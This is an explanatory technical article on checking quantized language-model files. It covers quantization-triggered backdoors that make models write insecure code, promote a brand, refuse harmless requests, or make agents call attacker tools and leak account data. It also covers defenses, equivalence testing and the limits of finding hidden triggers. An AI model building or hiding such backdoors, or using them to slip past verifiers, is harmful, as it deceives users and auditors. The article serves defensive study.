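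The tests used two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, and Llama-3.1-8B. The attack covered nine k-quant recipes, from Q2_K to Q6_K, and a single prepared source could target all nine. The table gives the results for one such source, based on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Harm | Unmodified model, full precision | Prepared model, full precision | Prepared model, Q4_K_M | Prepared model, worst recipe |
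|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code completions with a security flaw | 28.5% | 0% | 63.9% | 88.7% (Q3_K_S) |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.9% | 77.1% | 85.9% (Q5_K_S) |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.7% | 1.6% | 23.4% | 31.7% (Q3_K_L) |

Egashira and colleagues report in their summary that the three harms rose by 88.7, 85.0 and 30.1 percentage points from full precision to the worst quantization recipe. The rises for other recipes were often smaller.

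At full precision, the model that had been prepared to write insecure code after quantization looked safer than the original, which could attract users. Quantization hardly changed its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge across many subjects, which was 65.6% at full precision and 64.8% at Q4_K_M.

The attack can also remove safety training. In four smaller chat models, between 0% and 15% of harmful requests succeeded at full precision, compared with between 75% and 94% at Q4_K_M.

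The results outside GGUF were mixed. When the researchers prepared a small Qwen model for GPTQ, the share of code completions without a security flaw fell from 96% to 43% after quantization. The same approach barely worked for inserting a brand name, which appeared in only 1.1% of answers, up from 0.5%.

Liu and Tsai ran the published *Mind the Gap* code on a model with half a billion weights and did not get a working attack. The result suggests that the attack may take some effort to reproduce. However, the run was preliminary and the model was smaller than any in the original experiments, so it is weak evidence against the published results.

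An attacker also has to anticipate how others will quantize the model. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes outsiders, who can only target common defaults, from insiders at a vendor or integrator, who know the method in advance. An outsider who prepares one source model for nine quantization recipes depends much less on guessing the right one.

### Agents that misbehave only after quantization

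An agent's output can be a command that another program runs immediately, whereas a person usually reads a chatbot's answer before acting on it. In *AGENTQ*, Liu and Yan (2026) planted backdoors in six tool-using models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights. The backdoors made the models call a tool of the attacker's choice, insert the attacker's text into an otherwise correct call, or recommend a particular travel company. They activate only when the model has been quantized and the input contains a trigger.

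At full precision, the attack failed in all 18 combinations of model and task. After quantization to the most vulnerable of three formats for each combination, it succeeded in 76% to 100% of cases. The 8-bit format was the most vulnerable in five of the 18 combinations, so 8-bit quantization offers little protection against a source model prepared for this attack.

An earlier attack, applied directly, had damaged the models' ability to use tools. After quantization, one model typically made about five tool calls when the correct number was one, so users would probably have abandoned it. The AgentQ models mostly performed about as well as their unmodified versions, although the worst result was 29% lower.

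In a simulated banking task, one quantized agent copied private account values into an outgoing transaction in all 20 attempts for each value. The full-precision version did not do so in any of 100 attempts.

The NF4, FP4 and INT8 formats come from bitsandbytes, a library that quantizes a model while loading it. The user downloads only the full-precision files, and the quantized weights exist only in memory. Liu and Yan ran two servers from byte-identical files, and only the one set to 4 bits misbehaved. The download would pass a hash check in both cases.

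The attack was not tested on GGUF. In a small trial with other formats, it succeeded 87% of the time with AWQ but never with GPTQ, whose corrections to later columns disrupted it. But other attacks use unusually large weights to affect GPTQ, AWQ and GGUF alike, according to *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026).

### Why a rebuild succeeds

A source model can be prepared so that quantizing it produces harmful behavior. If a repackager honestly quantizes such a model, a rebuild reproduces the file exactly, including the quantized weights that cause the harmful behavior. The file is then faithfully derived from its source even though it behaves differently.

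| Check | Cheating quantizer | Prepared source |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the file from the source | Mismatch | Match |
| Check for the nearest codes in a k-quant | Wrong codes | No wrong codes |
| Compare the source with the developer's release | No difference | Differences, unless the developer prepared it |
| Test the source's behavior | Normal | Normal |
| Compare the source's behavior with the quantized file's | Differs when the trigger appears | Differs, sometimes only when a trigger appears |

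As with any rebuild, the mismatch in the first row proves tampering only if all honest rebuilds agree.

The proposal for attested quantization on Hugging Face's issue tracker confuses the two attacks. It describes 2025 research as adding malicious behavior to a clean full-precision model during quantization, with a success rate of 88.7%. The figure matches *Mind the Gap*, but in that paper's attack, the attacker prepares the full-precision model and an innocent third party quantizes it. The 88.7% is also the largest rise in insecure code for one model, not a general success rate.

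The mistake matters because, under the proposal, a repackager who quantized a source prepared for this attack could truthfully sign a statement naming that source and the quantization method. Hugging Face would then label the harmful file as verified.

### When a prepared source concerns repackaging

This backdoor requires someone to change the full-precision weights before quantization, so a repackager who faithfully rounds the developer's own release cannot introduce it. If a tensor comparison shows that the repackager started from the original release, only the developer, or someone with access to the developer's systems, could have prepared the backdoor.

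The risk is greater when an intermediary publishes its own full-precision version and others quantize that. Suppose a developer releases a model, a second party publishes a version fine-tuned for programming, and a third party converts that version to GGUF. If the third party is honest and publishes every input needed for a rebuild, the rebuild would match, but it would only show that the GGUF file was made from the second party's weights.

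Comparing those weights with the developer's release helps if the second party claims to have changed nothing, but much less if it openly fine-tuned the model, because the weights should then differ. Liu and Yan also found that several statistics of their prepared weights, such as how many lay close to rounding boundaries, matched those of the unmodified model to three or four significant figures. A verifier could see that someone had changed the model but could not tell from these statistics that the change was malicious.

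The same problem can arise with a repackager's unquantized GGUF file, unless the verifier has compared it with the original release.

*Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* describes an attack that uses only a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights that users combine with an existing model. The attacker does not change the base model or the quantizer and does not know which quantization settings the victim will use. The base model could therefore pass every check in the table, so a user needs to examine any adapter separately.

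### Comparing behavior at several precisions

Liu and Yan recommend running the same inputs through a model at full precision and in each quantized format, then investigating any difference. This requires the source model and enough memory to run it. Each format needs its own test, because no single format was always the most vulnerable to AgentQ.

The comparison works well when the harm appears on ordinary inputs. In the *Mind the Gap* experiment, the full-precision model refused about 2% of harmless requests, and the Q4_K_M version refused about 23%. But the tester has to measure the right behavior. Someone who checks only whether generated code runs could miss security flaws in it.

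A backdoor that also needs an input trigger is harder to find. Without the trigger, the AgentQ models never called the attacker's tool, so a comparison on ordinary requests would have shown nothing unusual. Liu and Yan suggest combining the comparison with a search for triggers, but no such search can cover every possible input.

### Noise and altered rounding

A user with the full-precision weights can try to disrupt the backdoor without knowing what it does. The simplest way is to add a little random noise to the weights before quantizing them. This changes some of the quantized codes, and the attack depends on most codes staying as the attacker planned. For a matrix with a quantization step of 0.0054, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 would change about 15% of the codes.

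Egashira and colleagues found that this amount of noise restored the original level of code security in Qwen2.5-3B without much loss of quality. For Llama-3.1-8B, a tenth as much was enough, and the full amount noticeably reduced quality. The right amount therefore depends on the model, and a user who does not know what the attack does cannot easily find that amount by testing.

Other defenses choose the rounding directions more carefully. *Nearest is Not Dearest* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2024) introduced EFRAP, a defense designed for image classifiers. It rounds selected weights away from the nearest value to disrupt the backdoor while preserving each layer's outputs. *Breaking the Rounding Trap* introduced QuantGuard, which adjusts rounding in language models before quantization. It uses an iterative optimization, with 1,000 harmless text samples in the original tests.

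Seo, Park and Park (2026) compared their own method, *ReQOR*, with QuantGuard and noise. They used three attacks, three kinds of harm and four models with roughly 1.5 to 3 billion weights. For each combination, they averaged the attack's success over INT8, NF4 and FP4. They separately tested an attack that adds unusually large weights to the source, making the quantization steps so coarse that other weights round to zero.

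| Defense | Highest average success, three attacks | Change in MMLU score, in points | Average success, large-weight attack | Additional memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 68.2% | None |
| Noise of 0.001 | 10.9% | −2.7 to +0.7 | 58.7% | None |
| QuantGuard | 63.0% | −0.3 to +1.4 | 69.4% | None |
| ReQOR, small version | 11.8% | +0.5 to +2.3 | 6.9% | 3% |
| ReQOR, full version | 11.3% | +0.9 to +3.2 | 0.3% | 74% |

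QuantGuard kept attack success below 4% in 35 of the 36 combinations; the exception was 63%. Its failure against the large-weight attack is more serious. Seo and colleagues suggest that changing the rounding direction may not help when the attack has distorted the values that weights can be rounded to.

### Repairing the outputs with ReQOR

ReQOR leaves the quantized weights alone and corrects the outputs of the model's layers. It first runs the quantized model on 50 harmless prompts and gives each layer's inputs to the full-precision version of that layer as well. It then finds the directions in which the two outputs differ most. A small adapter corrects the quantized output in those directions:

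repaired output = quantized output + P × (full-precision output − quantized output)

Here P keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the chosen directions. The small version uses up to 32 directions per layer, and the full version uses all those found. On average, the small version increased model size from 2.81 to 2.90 gibibytes, and the full version increased it to 4.90. Once the adapter is ready, the user no longer needs the full-precision model.

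Seo and colleagues did not test GGUF or attacks designed to keep the differences small on harmless prompts. Such attacks might cause ReQOR to repair the wrong directions. The method assumes that the source behaves well at full precision, so it would not remove a backdoor already active there.

### What these defenses do to verification

Noise, EFRAP and QuantGuard all change the quantized codes. Liu and Tsai note that defenses which re-round weights depart from the standard procedure, so the protected file no longer matches a normal rebuild. It would also fail the nearest-code test. A verifier would see weights rounded the wrong way, as in a file from a cheating quantizer, and could not tell from those codes alone whether the rounding was meant to add a backdoor or remove one.

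A repackager could make the noise reproducible by publishing the exact random numbers or the program and seed that generated them. QuantGuard's results would be harder to reproduce exactly, because its optimization may give slightly different results on different hardware, as GPTQ can. Users can avoid the problem by verifying the published file first and then making their own protected copy from the source.

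ReQOR avoids this conflict because it puts its correction in a separate adapter and leaves the quantized file unchanged, so a verifier can still rebuild that file bit for bit. An adapter from someone else needs its own check, but a user who has the source can compute the adapter directly.

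## Measuring whether two versions behave alike on ordinary inputs

Rebuilding a quantized file or checking its codes can confirm where it came from, but doesn't measure how well it works. To find out whether the file behaves like the original, testers mostly use benchmark accuracy, perplexity, KL divergence or churn, and each can miss a change that another detects.

### Benchmark accuracy and perplexity

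Benchmark accuracy is the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model solves. Kurt measured it for versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct quantized with llama.cpp. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Q5_K_S scored 75.7%, Q6_K 78.2% and Q8_0 77.5%. Each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so these results don't show which of the three is most accurate.

The scoring rule can affect a model's score more than quantization does. The earlier scores come from a lenient rule for finding the answer in the model's output. Under a strict rule, the same versions scored 17.1%, 20.2% and 23.5%. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, raised one unquantized model's GSM8K score from 23% to 57% by changing only this rule. A fair comparison therefore needs the same prompts, settings and scoring program for both versions.

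Perplexity needs no tasks, only a text. The tester runs the model over the text and records the probability it gives to each token that actually comes next:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gives the first actual token, and so on for all N tokens. A model that always gives the actual token a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10, and lower values are better.

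Perplexity depends only on the probabilities a model gives to the tokens that appear in the text, so it ignores how the model divides the remaining probability among other tokens. Two versions can also have the same perplexity while giving the text's tokens different probabilities, because gains at some positions can cancel losses at others.

| Position | Original's probabilities for A and B | Quantized version's probabilities | KL divergence |
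|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.335 |
| 2 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.382 |

Both versions have a perplexity of 1 ÷ √(0.8 × 0.4) = 1.77, although they prefer different tokens at both positions.

### KL divergence between next-token distributions

KL divergence compares the two versions' probabilities for every possible next token. If P is the original's distribution and Q the quantized version's, then

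KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) × ln(P(t) ÷ Q(t))

where the sum runs over all tokens t. At the first position in the table, this gives 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.6) = 0.335. The average over both positions is 0.358. KL divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so differences at separate positions can't cancel.

llama.cpp's perplexity tool measures it in two runs. The first runs the original over a text and saves its scores for every token. The second runs the quantized version over the same text and compares. According to *Perplexity*, the tool's guide, the saved file rounds the scores to 16 bits to save space, so even the unquantized model shows a small difference from itself. *Shifter Quantization* (2026), which tests new number formats with this procedure, also reports top-1 agreement, the share of positions where both versions rank the same token first.

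Typical values depend on the precision and the text. localbench's *GGUF Quantization Quality Benchmark* notes that Q4_K_M versions usually score 0.01 to 0.03 on Wikipedia text with short contexts. Its own tests use real inputs of up to about 30,000 tokens and give higher values.

At 8 bits, the values are about a tenth as large. *Task-Phase-Conditioned Expert Routing Is Not a Reliable Proxy for Quantization Sensitivity* (2026) takes this ratio from *measuring model quantisation quality with kl divergence* (2026), a blog post in which McLeod tested six MLX versions of Qwen3.6-27B. The ratio implies a value of roughly 0.001 to 0.003 for an 8-bit version on Wikipedia text. Other models do worse at low precision, and *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) reports values between 0.1 and 1 for its 4-bit and 3-bit models. So a verifier can't apply one threshold to every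 model and text.

The precision of the calculation also matters when comparing 8-bit models, because the true differences are so small. In the same work, converting the models' scores from FP16 to BF16 before the comparison changed the values reported for 8-bit models by 31% to 124%.

An average can also hide rare changes. A KL divergence of 5 at one position in 10,000 adds only 0.0005 to the average. McLeod therefore also reports the highest 5% and 1% of values and the maximum. These figures cover only the chosen text. The tool also compares single next tokens, so it doesn't measure how small differences build up over a long answer.

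### Churn behind a stable score

Churn is the share of test items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 tasks, and its quantized version fails seven of those but solves five that the original failed. Accuracy falls by two percentage points, but churn is 12%.

Singh collected published item-by-item results for 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. The models ranged from 1.3 billion to 405 billion weights. Median churn was 12.0%, about five times the median net change in accuracy of 2.2 points. Within a typical comparison, the ratio was closer to four.

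In 145 comparisons, the two versions had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of these they still differed on individual items, with a median churn of 9.2%. In the most extreme case, out of 198 questions, a quantized model failed 34 that the original answered correctly and correctly answered 34 that the original failed.

Newer quantized models differ less from their originals. In 309 comparisons from a vendor's releases of Llama 3.1, median churn was 4.8% and the median accuracy change was 0.9 points. For community versions of models from around 2023, the medians were 13.7% and 2.6 points. Churn was about five times the accuracy change in both groups. These data cover GPTQ, INT8, FP8 and similar formats, so the figures for GGUF may differ.

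Churn misses changes from one wrong answer to another, and it requires tasks with a clear right or wrong result. Random sampling also makes a model's answers vary between runs, so a tester should turn sampling off or first measure the churn between two runs of the original.

### Why finding no difference does not prove equivalence

Suppose a quantized version is truly three points less accurate than the original, with churn of 12%. On 200 tasks, the standard error of the measured difference is √(0.12/200), or 2.4 points. An ordinary significance test would miss the loss about three times in four, and the tester could report "no significant difference" only because the test was too small.

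An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that the versions are alike:

1. Before testing, the tester declares a margin, the largest difference in accuracy that they would consider unimportant.
2. They run both versions on the same items and calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference.
3. The versions pass only if the whole interval lies within the margin.

With a margin of two points, an interval from −1.5 to +0.8 passes, but one from −2.6 to +1.0 fails because it extends below −2, even though it includes zero.

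Singh gives a formula for the number of items, n:

n = ((1.6449 + 0.8416)² × disagreement rate) ÷ margin²

The disagreement rate is the churn. The first number limits the risk of wrongly passing a version to 5%. The second is meant to give two versions with no true difference an 80% chance of passing. For a churn of 12% and a margin of two points,

n = (2.4865² × 0.12) ÷ 0.02² = 1,855, rounded up.

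With 1,855 items, two equally accurate versions pass only about 60% of the time, not the intended 80%. Both ends of the interval must lie within the margin, but 0.8416 allows for a failure at only one end. Replacing it with 1.2816 corrects this and raises the requirement to 2,570 items.

The table shows the requirement for a two-point margin at the churn Singh found for several benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Median churn | Items by Singh's formula | Items for an 80% chance |
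|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 4.8% | 749 | About 1,040 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 7.7% | 1,184 | About 1,640 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 14.0% | 2,164 | About 3,000 |
| All 1,707 comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 | 2,570 |

The number of items needed depends on churn, not difficulty, so GPQA needs fewer than MMLU even though it is harder. Halving the margin quadruples that number. A real loss in accuracy also raises it. If the quantized version is truly one point worse, only one point of a two-point margin remains, and the test needs about 7,420 items at 12% churn.

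Few published results meet this standard. About 71% of Singh's comparisons showed neither equivalence within two points nor a significant difference.

Singh also audited 16 published claims, from research papers, model cards and vendors' documentation, that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None came with a margin declared in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave a measured result. No item-by-item outputs had been released for the tasks behind any of the claims, so nobody could rerun the comparisons from published data.

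The main problem was that readers could not check the claims. They may still be true, and Singh does not call any of them false. Eleven came with enough information to estimate how many test items were needed, and ten of those had been tested on enough items by Singh's formula.

Comparisons between quantization methods are even less certain, because two quantized versions can be more like each other than like the original. Singh compared GPTQ and AWQ on eight model-benchmark pairs, using five different samples of text. In five of the eight pairs, which method scored higher depended on the sample.

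### Faithful files that do not work

Patodiya tested whether 305 published files from Ollama's official library work at all. These included every suitable file of up to 8 gigabytes from 15 model lines that can write code. Patodiya first ran each file on 15 easy programming tasks, then used HumanEval+, a set of 164 Python tasks, to test the files that had solved at most two even though higher-precision versions of the same model did well.

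Seven files (2.3%) failed. Six solved none of the 164 tasks, and the seventh solved six. All seven were 2-bit or 3-bit versions of models with at most 4 billion weights: four of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, two of Llama-3.2-1B and one of Phi-3.5-mini.

Some failures were easy to miss. When Patodiya asked for a function that returns the length of a text, one Qwen file produced a string of unrelated words. Another wrote a fluent introduction, the function's first line and a description of what it does, but left out the rest of the code.

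The Qwen and Phi files are the five mentioned earlier. Patodiya rebuilt them exactly without an importance matrix, so they were genuine quantizations. The two Llama files remain unexplained because Patodiya did not rebuild them.

Adding an importance matrix made a large difference to the number of tasks Qwen2.5-Coder-3B solved, as the table shows. The versions compared had the same source weights, and each tensor had the same type across versions.

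| Version | Without a matrix | With a matrix |
|---|---|---|
| q2_K | 0 | 106–113 |
| q3_K_S | 0 | At most 30 |
| q3_K_M | 0 | 76–89 |
| q3_K_L | 0 | 80–86 |

Ollama's 4-bit version solved 132. The ranges come from two matrices, one computed from Wikipedia text and one from Python code. The code matrix gave slightly better results. Patodiya could not explain why the 2-bit version then outperformed the larger 3-bit ones.

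The quantization recipe also affected Phi-3.5-mini's score. Ollama's file stores 32 attention tensors in Q2_K, while llama.cpp's current recipe stores them in Q3_K. Using Q3_K alone raised the score from 0 to 21, and adding an importance matrix raised it to 37. The 4-bit version scored 74.

The same quantization recipe can ruin one model but leave a closely related one working. Ollama made its 2-bit and 3-bit versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B the same way, also without a matrix, and they solved 13 to 15 of the 15 easy tasks. But the 2-bit version solved only 10 of 49 harder tasks, compared with 28 for a 4-bit version.

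A faithful file can therefore be useless, and the only way to find out is to run it. The 15-task test takes about 30 seconds per file on a consumer graphics card, not counting the download. Patodiya ran further tasks on 66 files that had passed the test, and all 66 files worked. The test covers only Python programming, so a file could pass and still fail at something else.

The five rebuilt files could also be identified by their perplexity, which was 27 to 5,700 times that of the unquantized model. However, perplexity was a poor guide to how well a damaged model worked. The q3_K_M version of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B made with a matrix had about six times the original's perplexity but still solved at least 76 tasks.

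### Choosing the right comparison copy

The first version of Patodiya's study wrongly concluded that Ollama's failing Qwen and Phi files were defective conversions. It had compared them with bartowski's files at the same quantization levels, which worked. But bartowski had used an importance matrix and Ollama had not, so the comparison measured the effect of the matrix, not a fault in Ollama's conversion.

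A verifier's comparison copy must be made with the same recipe as the published file, including the same importance matrix, or no matrix if the published file used none. If the copy fails in the same way as the published file, the recipe or the model is the likely cause. If only the published file fails, the verifier needs to look for the cause in that file.

The same approach can help when a bit-for-bit rebuild isn't possible. The verifier measures the KL divergence from the original for both the published file and their own copy. A much larger value for the published file suggests that the two differ in more than their build environment. Similar values are weaker evidence that the build environment is the only difference, since the edits to single answers described earlier would hardly affect the average over ordinary text.

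The reference copy must also be independent of the file being checked. Ollama's Phi-3.5 file, for example, has the same tensors as the Hugging Face upload mentioned earlier, so using that upload as the reference would only compare the tensors with themselves.

### Tests that use only a model's text

Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which may quantize the model without saying so. These users cannot inspect the weights the company runs and often cannot see token probabilities, so researchers have developed tests that need only the returned text.

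*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the question of whether two versions behave alike as a comparison of two samples. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from a service hosting the model and from the original weights, then counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If two answers from the original match at 20 positions on average, two from the service also match at 20, and one from each match at 18, the test statistic is 20 + 20 − 2 × 18 = 4. To check whether chance could explain this value, the tester repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two groups and recalculates the statistic.

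With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected a range of changes, including quantization and watermarks, with a median probability of 77%. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models.

A later paper, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), found that the same test detected 8-bit versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. This partly conflicts with the earlier study, which reported good results for 8-bit models too. Cai and colleagues also trained text classifiers to tell four models from their 8-bit versions, but the classifiers did no better than guessing. Benchmark scores were also nearly the same. For example, Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU at full precision and 77.8% in FP8.

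Checking whether answers matched exactly did not work either. Even when the services always chose the most likely token, none of their answers to 100 prompts exactly matched a local copy's. Token probabilities were a stronger signal, but they also varied with software and hardware, and many services don't provide them.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposed ranking each answer from a service among many answers from the original model. If the service runs the same model, the ranks should be evenly spread. This method detected a 4-bit version of Gemma-2-9B more reliably than earlier tests.

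But honest services also differ, for example in their sampling settings and default system prompts. *API-TAIL* (2026) adjusted both tests so that they would not flag such differences. Neither could then detect a service that answered 10% of 200 requests with another model. API-TAIL's own method detected such a service at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. However, the substitutes were different models, not quantized copies, and the method treats FP8 service as honest.

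*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes a more sensitive test with the opposite problem. The test asks models for random numbers and strings, then compares the patterns in their answers. It flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model. Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences to quantization and low-level software, so a flag shows that two services differ, but not that either is dishonest.

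Someone with both files on their own computer has much better options, because they can compare probabilities directly or give both versions the same random seed. *DiFR* (2025) explains that a shared seed makes generation nearly deterministic, which leaves far fewer ways for a changed model to produce acceptable answers.

### Vendor verifiers

Some developers test the companies that host their models. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, started doing so after users reported problems with tool calls. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each provider and compares the responses with those from Moonshot AI's own service. It checks whether the model calls a tool in the same cases and whether the calls are correctly formatted.

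The first check uses the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the provider's tool calls that Moonshot's service also made, and recall is the share of Moonshot's calls that the provider made. Because sampling is random, Moonshot's service averaged only 76% when tested against itself on K2 Thinking, so Moonshot accepts scores above 73%.

In the results of 15 November 2025, 11 of 13 other deployments of K2 Thinking met this limit, and the lowest scored 68%. The share of calls with the correct format ranged from 83% to 100%. A deployment can do well on one check and fail the other. For an earlier K2 model, Groq's calls all had the correct format, but its F1 score was 70%, below the 80% limit for that model.

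A low score doesn't show that a provider has altered or quantized the weights. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes running Moonshot's published weights in the inference program vLLM and getting very poor results at first.

Moonshot released a broader test with Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the test first checks whether a provider enforces the right sampling settings, since wrong settings had caused many of the reported problems. It then covers images, tool calls, programming and long mathematical answers, which can expose quantization damage that short answers don't show. The full test took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. In the announcement, Moonshot promised a public leaderboard but gave scores only for its own service.

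Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) independently compared 103 hosted versions of six open models with reference copies that the company ran from the official weights. In tests from October and early November 2026, 24 of the 103 scored significantly below their reference. The main causes were limits on answer length, less reasoning and faulty handling of tool calls.

Quantization was not among the main causes. The reference for GLM-5.3 Flash used FP8, and all three services known to run it in FP4 scored between 97.2 and 104.2 on a scale where the reference is 100. Their confidence intervals all included 100, but the intervals average about ±4.3 points, so this result does not prove equivalence within a margin of, for example, two points.

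## Why testing outputs cannot rule out a hidden trigger

Two versions of a model can pass an equivalence test on ordinary inputs and still differ on an input the test doesn't include. Accidental damage usually affects many prompts, so testing a modest sample is enough to find it. But someone who plants a backdoor can choose a trigger that a tester will almost never try.

### How many clean tests are enough

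Suppose a hidden difference appears on a fraction p of the prompts a tester might draw. As with random checks of a file's blocks, n independent prompts all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 0.05, so the tester needs

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

If the difference appears on one prompt in 10,000, the tester needs 29,956 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A tester who runs only the 164 tasks of HumanEval+ would miss it 98% of the time. If all 164 tasks look normal, the tester can conclude only that the difference probably appears on less than 1.8% of tasks of that kind.

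Suppose the trigger is a sequence of five specific tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are 100,000⁵ = 10²⁵ such sequences. A tester who tries random five-token prompts needs about 3 × 10²⁵ of them for a 95% chance of hitting the trigger, which would take some 950 billion years at a million tests per second.

The formula also assumes that the tester recognizes the hidden behavior whenever it appears. A plausible wrong answer or a subtle security flaw is easy to overlook, and a tester who notices only half of these cases needs twice as many prompts.

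### Why p depends on the tester's prompts

For the same trigger, p can vary greatly depending on which prompts the tester uses. A random prompt of 1,000 tokens has 996 places where a five-token trigger could start, so it gives a p about a thousand times higher than a five-token prompt would, but the search is still hopeless. If the trigger is a common phrase, a tester may find it quickly by using real conversations instead of random tokens.

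Other triggers depend on the user's circumstances. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) used triggers such as the user's city, a range of internet addresses and the language of the request. If a backdoor activates when the system prompt gives the user's location as Reykjavik, p is 1 if a tester's system prompts always give that location and 0 if they never do. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) mentions models that change their behavior according to the year in the system prompt, so p could go from 0 to 1 when the year changes.

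*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) distinguishes how often a trigger appears in testing from how often it appears in use. The two rates can differ by accident, as when engineers test a self-driving car mostly in dry weather and its owner lives somewhere snowy. An attacker can also make them differ deliberately by putting the trigger in a web page that an agent will read, however rare the trigger was in testing.

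*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger also activated the backdoors it tested, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. Both effects raise p, but even if a thousand other sequences activated the five-token backdoor, a tester would still need about 3 × 10²² random five-token prompts.

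A tester can also choose each prompt based on earlier answers. This helps if prompts close to a trigger produce slightly unusual answers. In the worst case it doesn't help, as Srivastava shows with triggers scattered as if at random among all possible inputs. Until a prompt hits a trigger, the answers give no clue to where the triggers are, so m prompts have at most an m × p chance of hitting one.

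### What Goldwasser and colleagues proved

Cryptography can make a trigger even harder to find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies classifiers that sort inputs into two categories. It proves separate results for black-box access, where the tester sees only outputs, and white-box access, where the tester also sees the weights.

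The black-box result applies to any classifier. The attacker adds a component that reads part of each input as a message and the rest as a digital signature. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the normal output. The model contains the public key, but only the attacker has the private key.

The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. If it holds, no efficient algorithm that can query both the original and altered classifiers can find even one input on which they differ.

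Access to the weights doesn't help anyone find such an input either, but it can reveal that the backdoor exists, because the construction doesn't hide the signature check. A model repackaged with this component added could pass every output test but would fail a tensor comparison.

The white-box result covers two simple types of network with one hidden layer. In the first, called random Fourier features, the training program chooses the hidden layer's numbers g and b at random and trains only the output weights w:

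output = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

The attacker replaces the random numbers with ones that look random but share a secret pattern. Adding a secret vector to any input then shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the cosines' signs and therefore the classification.

No efficient algorithm can distinguish this network from an honestly trained one, even with the weights and the training data. The proof relies on the hardness of certain problems about high-dimensional lattices, as does encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The second type of network uses a different hidden layer, and its proof relies on the hardness of finding a faint pattern in noisy data when the pattern involves only a few coordinates.

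### Why the proof does not cover every edited language model

The theorems show that an attacker can build some undetectable backdoors. But fine-tuning a language model or editing a few of its rows is normally much cruder than that, and often leaves statistical traces in the weights.

The white-box construction also depends on a hidden layer that stays random, but training a language model adjusts all its layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training.

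The auditor in the white-box theorem also has no honest copy of the network and must decide whether it came from honest or tampered training. That is harder than checking a repackaged file against the original release, which only requires finding out whether the weights have changed. The theorem is therefore more relevant to a backdoor planted before the original release.

Later work extends the theory to larger networks. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes two results from 2026. Choudhary and colleagues showed how to hide backdoors in pretrained image models so that no efficient auditor can detect them from the weights. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa proved that, for one class of deep networks, even an auditor with unlimited computing power would fail. In 2024, Draguns and colleagues had already built cryptographic circuits into the weights of transformers,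 the type of network behind most language models.

Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that attackers who influence a model only through the labels of its training examples can't install a trigger rule that is too hard for a defender to learn. The model has to learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with equally many labeled examples can run the same training and learn it too.

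In Kaneko's tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attacker installed a simple secret rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better than guessing.

The defender needs examples of inputs that activate the backdoor, which a tester usually lacks. The result also doesn't cover a repackager who edits the weights directly.

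### Running both versions side by side

A verifier who has the original model can give both versions the same prompt and compare their logits and activations as well as their answers. Logits are the scores a model gives to every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. Activations are the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Both can differ even when the two versions choose the same token.

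A trigger can affect the activations long before it affects the output. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, an open model. Its developers planted a harmless trigger of nine Latin tokens that makes it switch from English to French. The model combines these tokens into a single internal signal in the first 10% to 20% of its layers, but tests of the activations classify the text as English until late in the network.

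*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied similar triggers in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. It used sparse autoencoders to break activations down into simpler features, some of which separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly.

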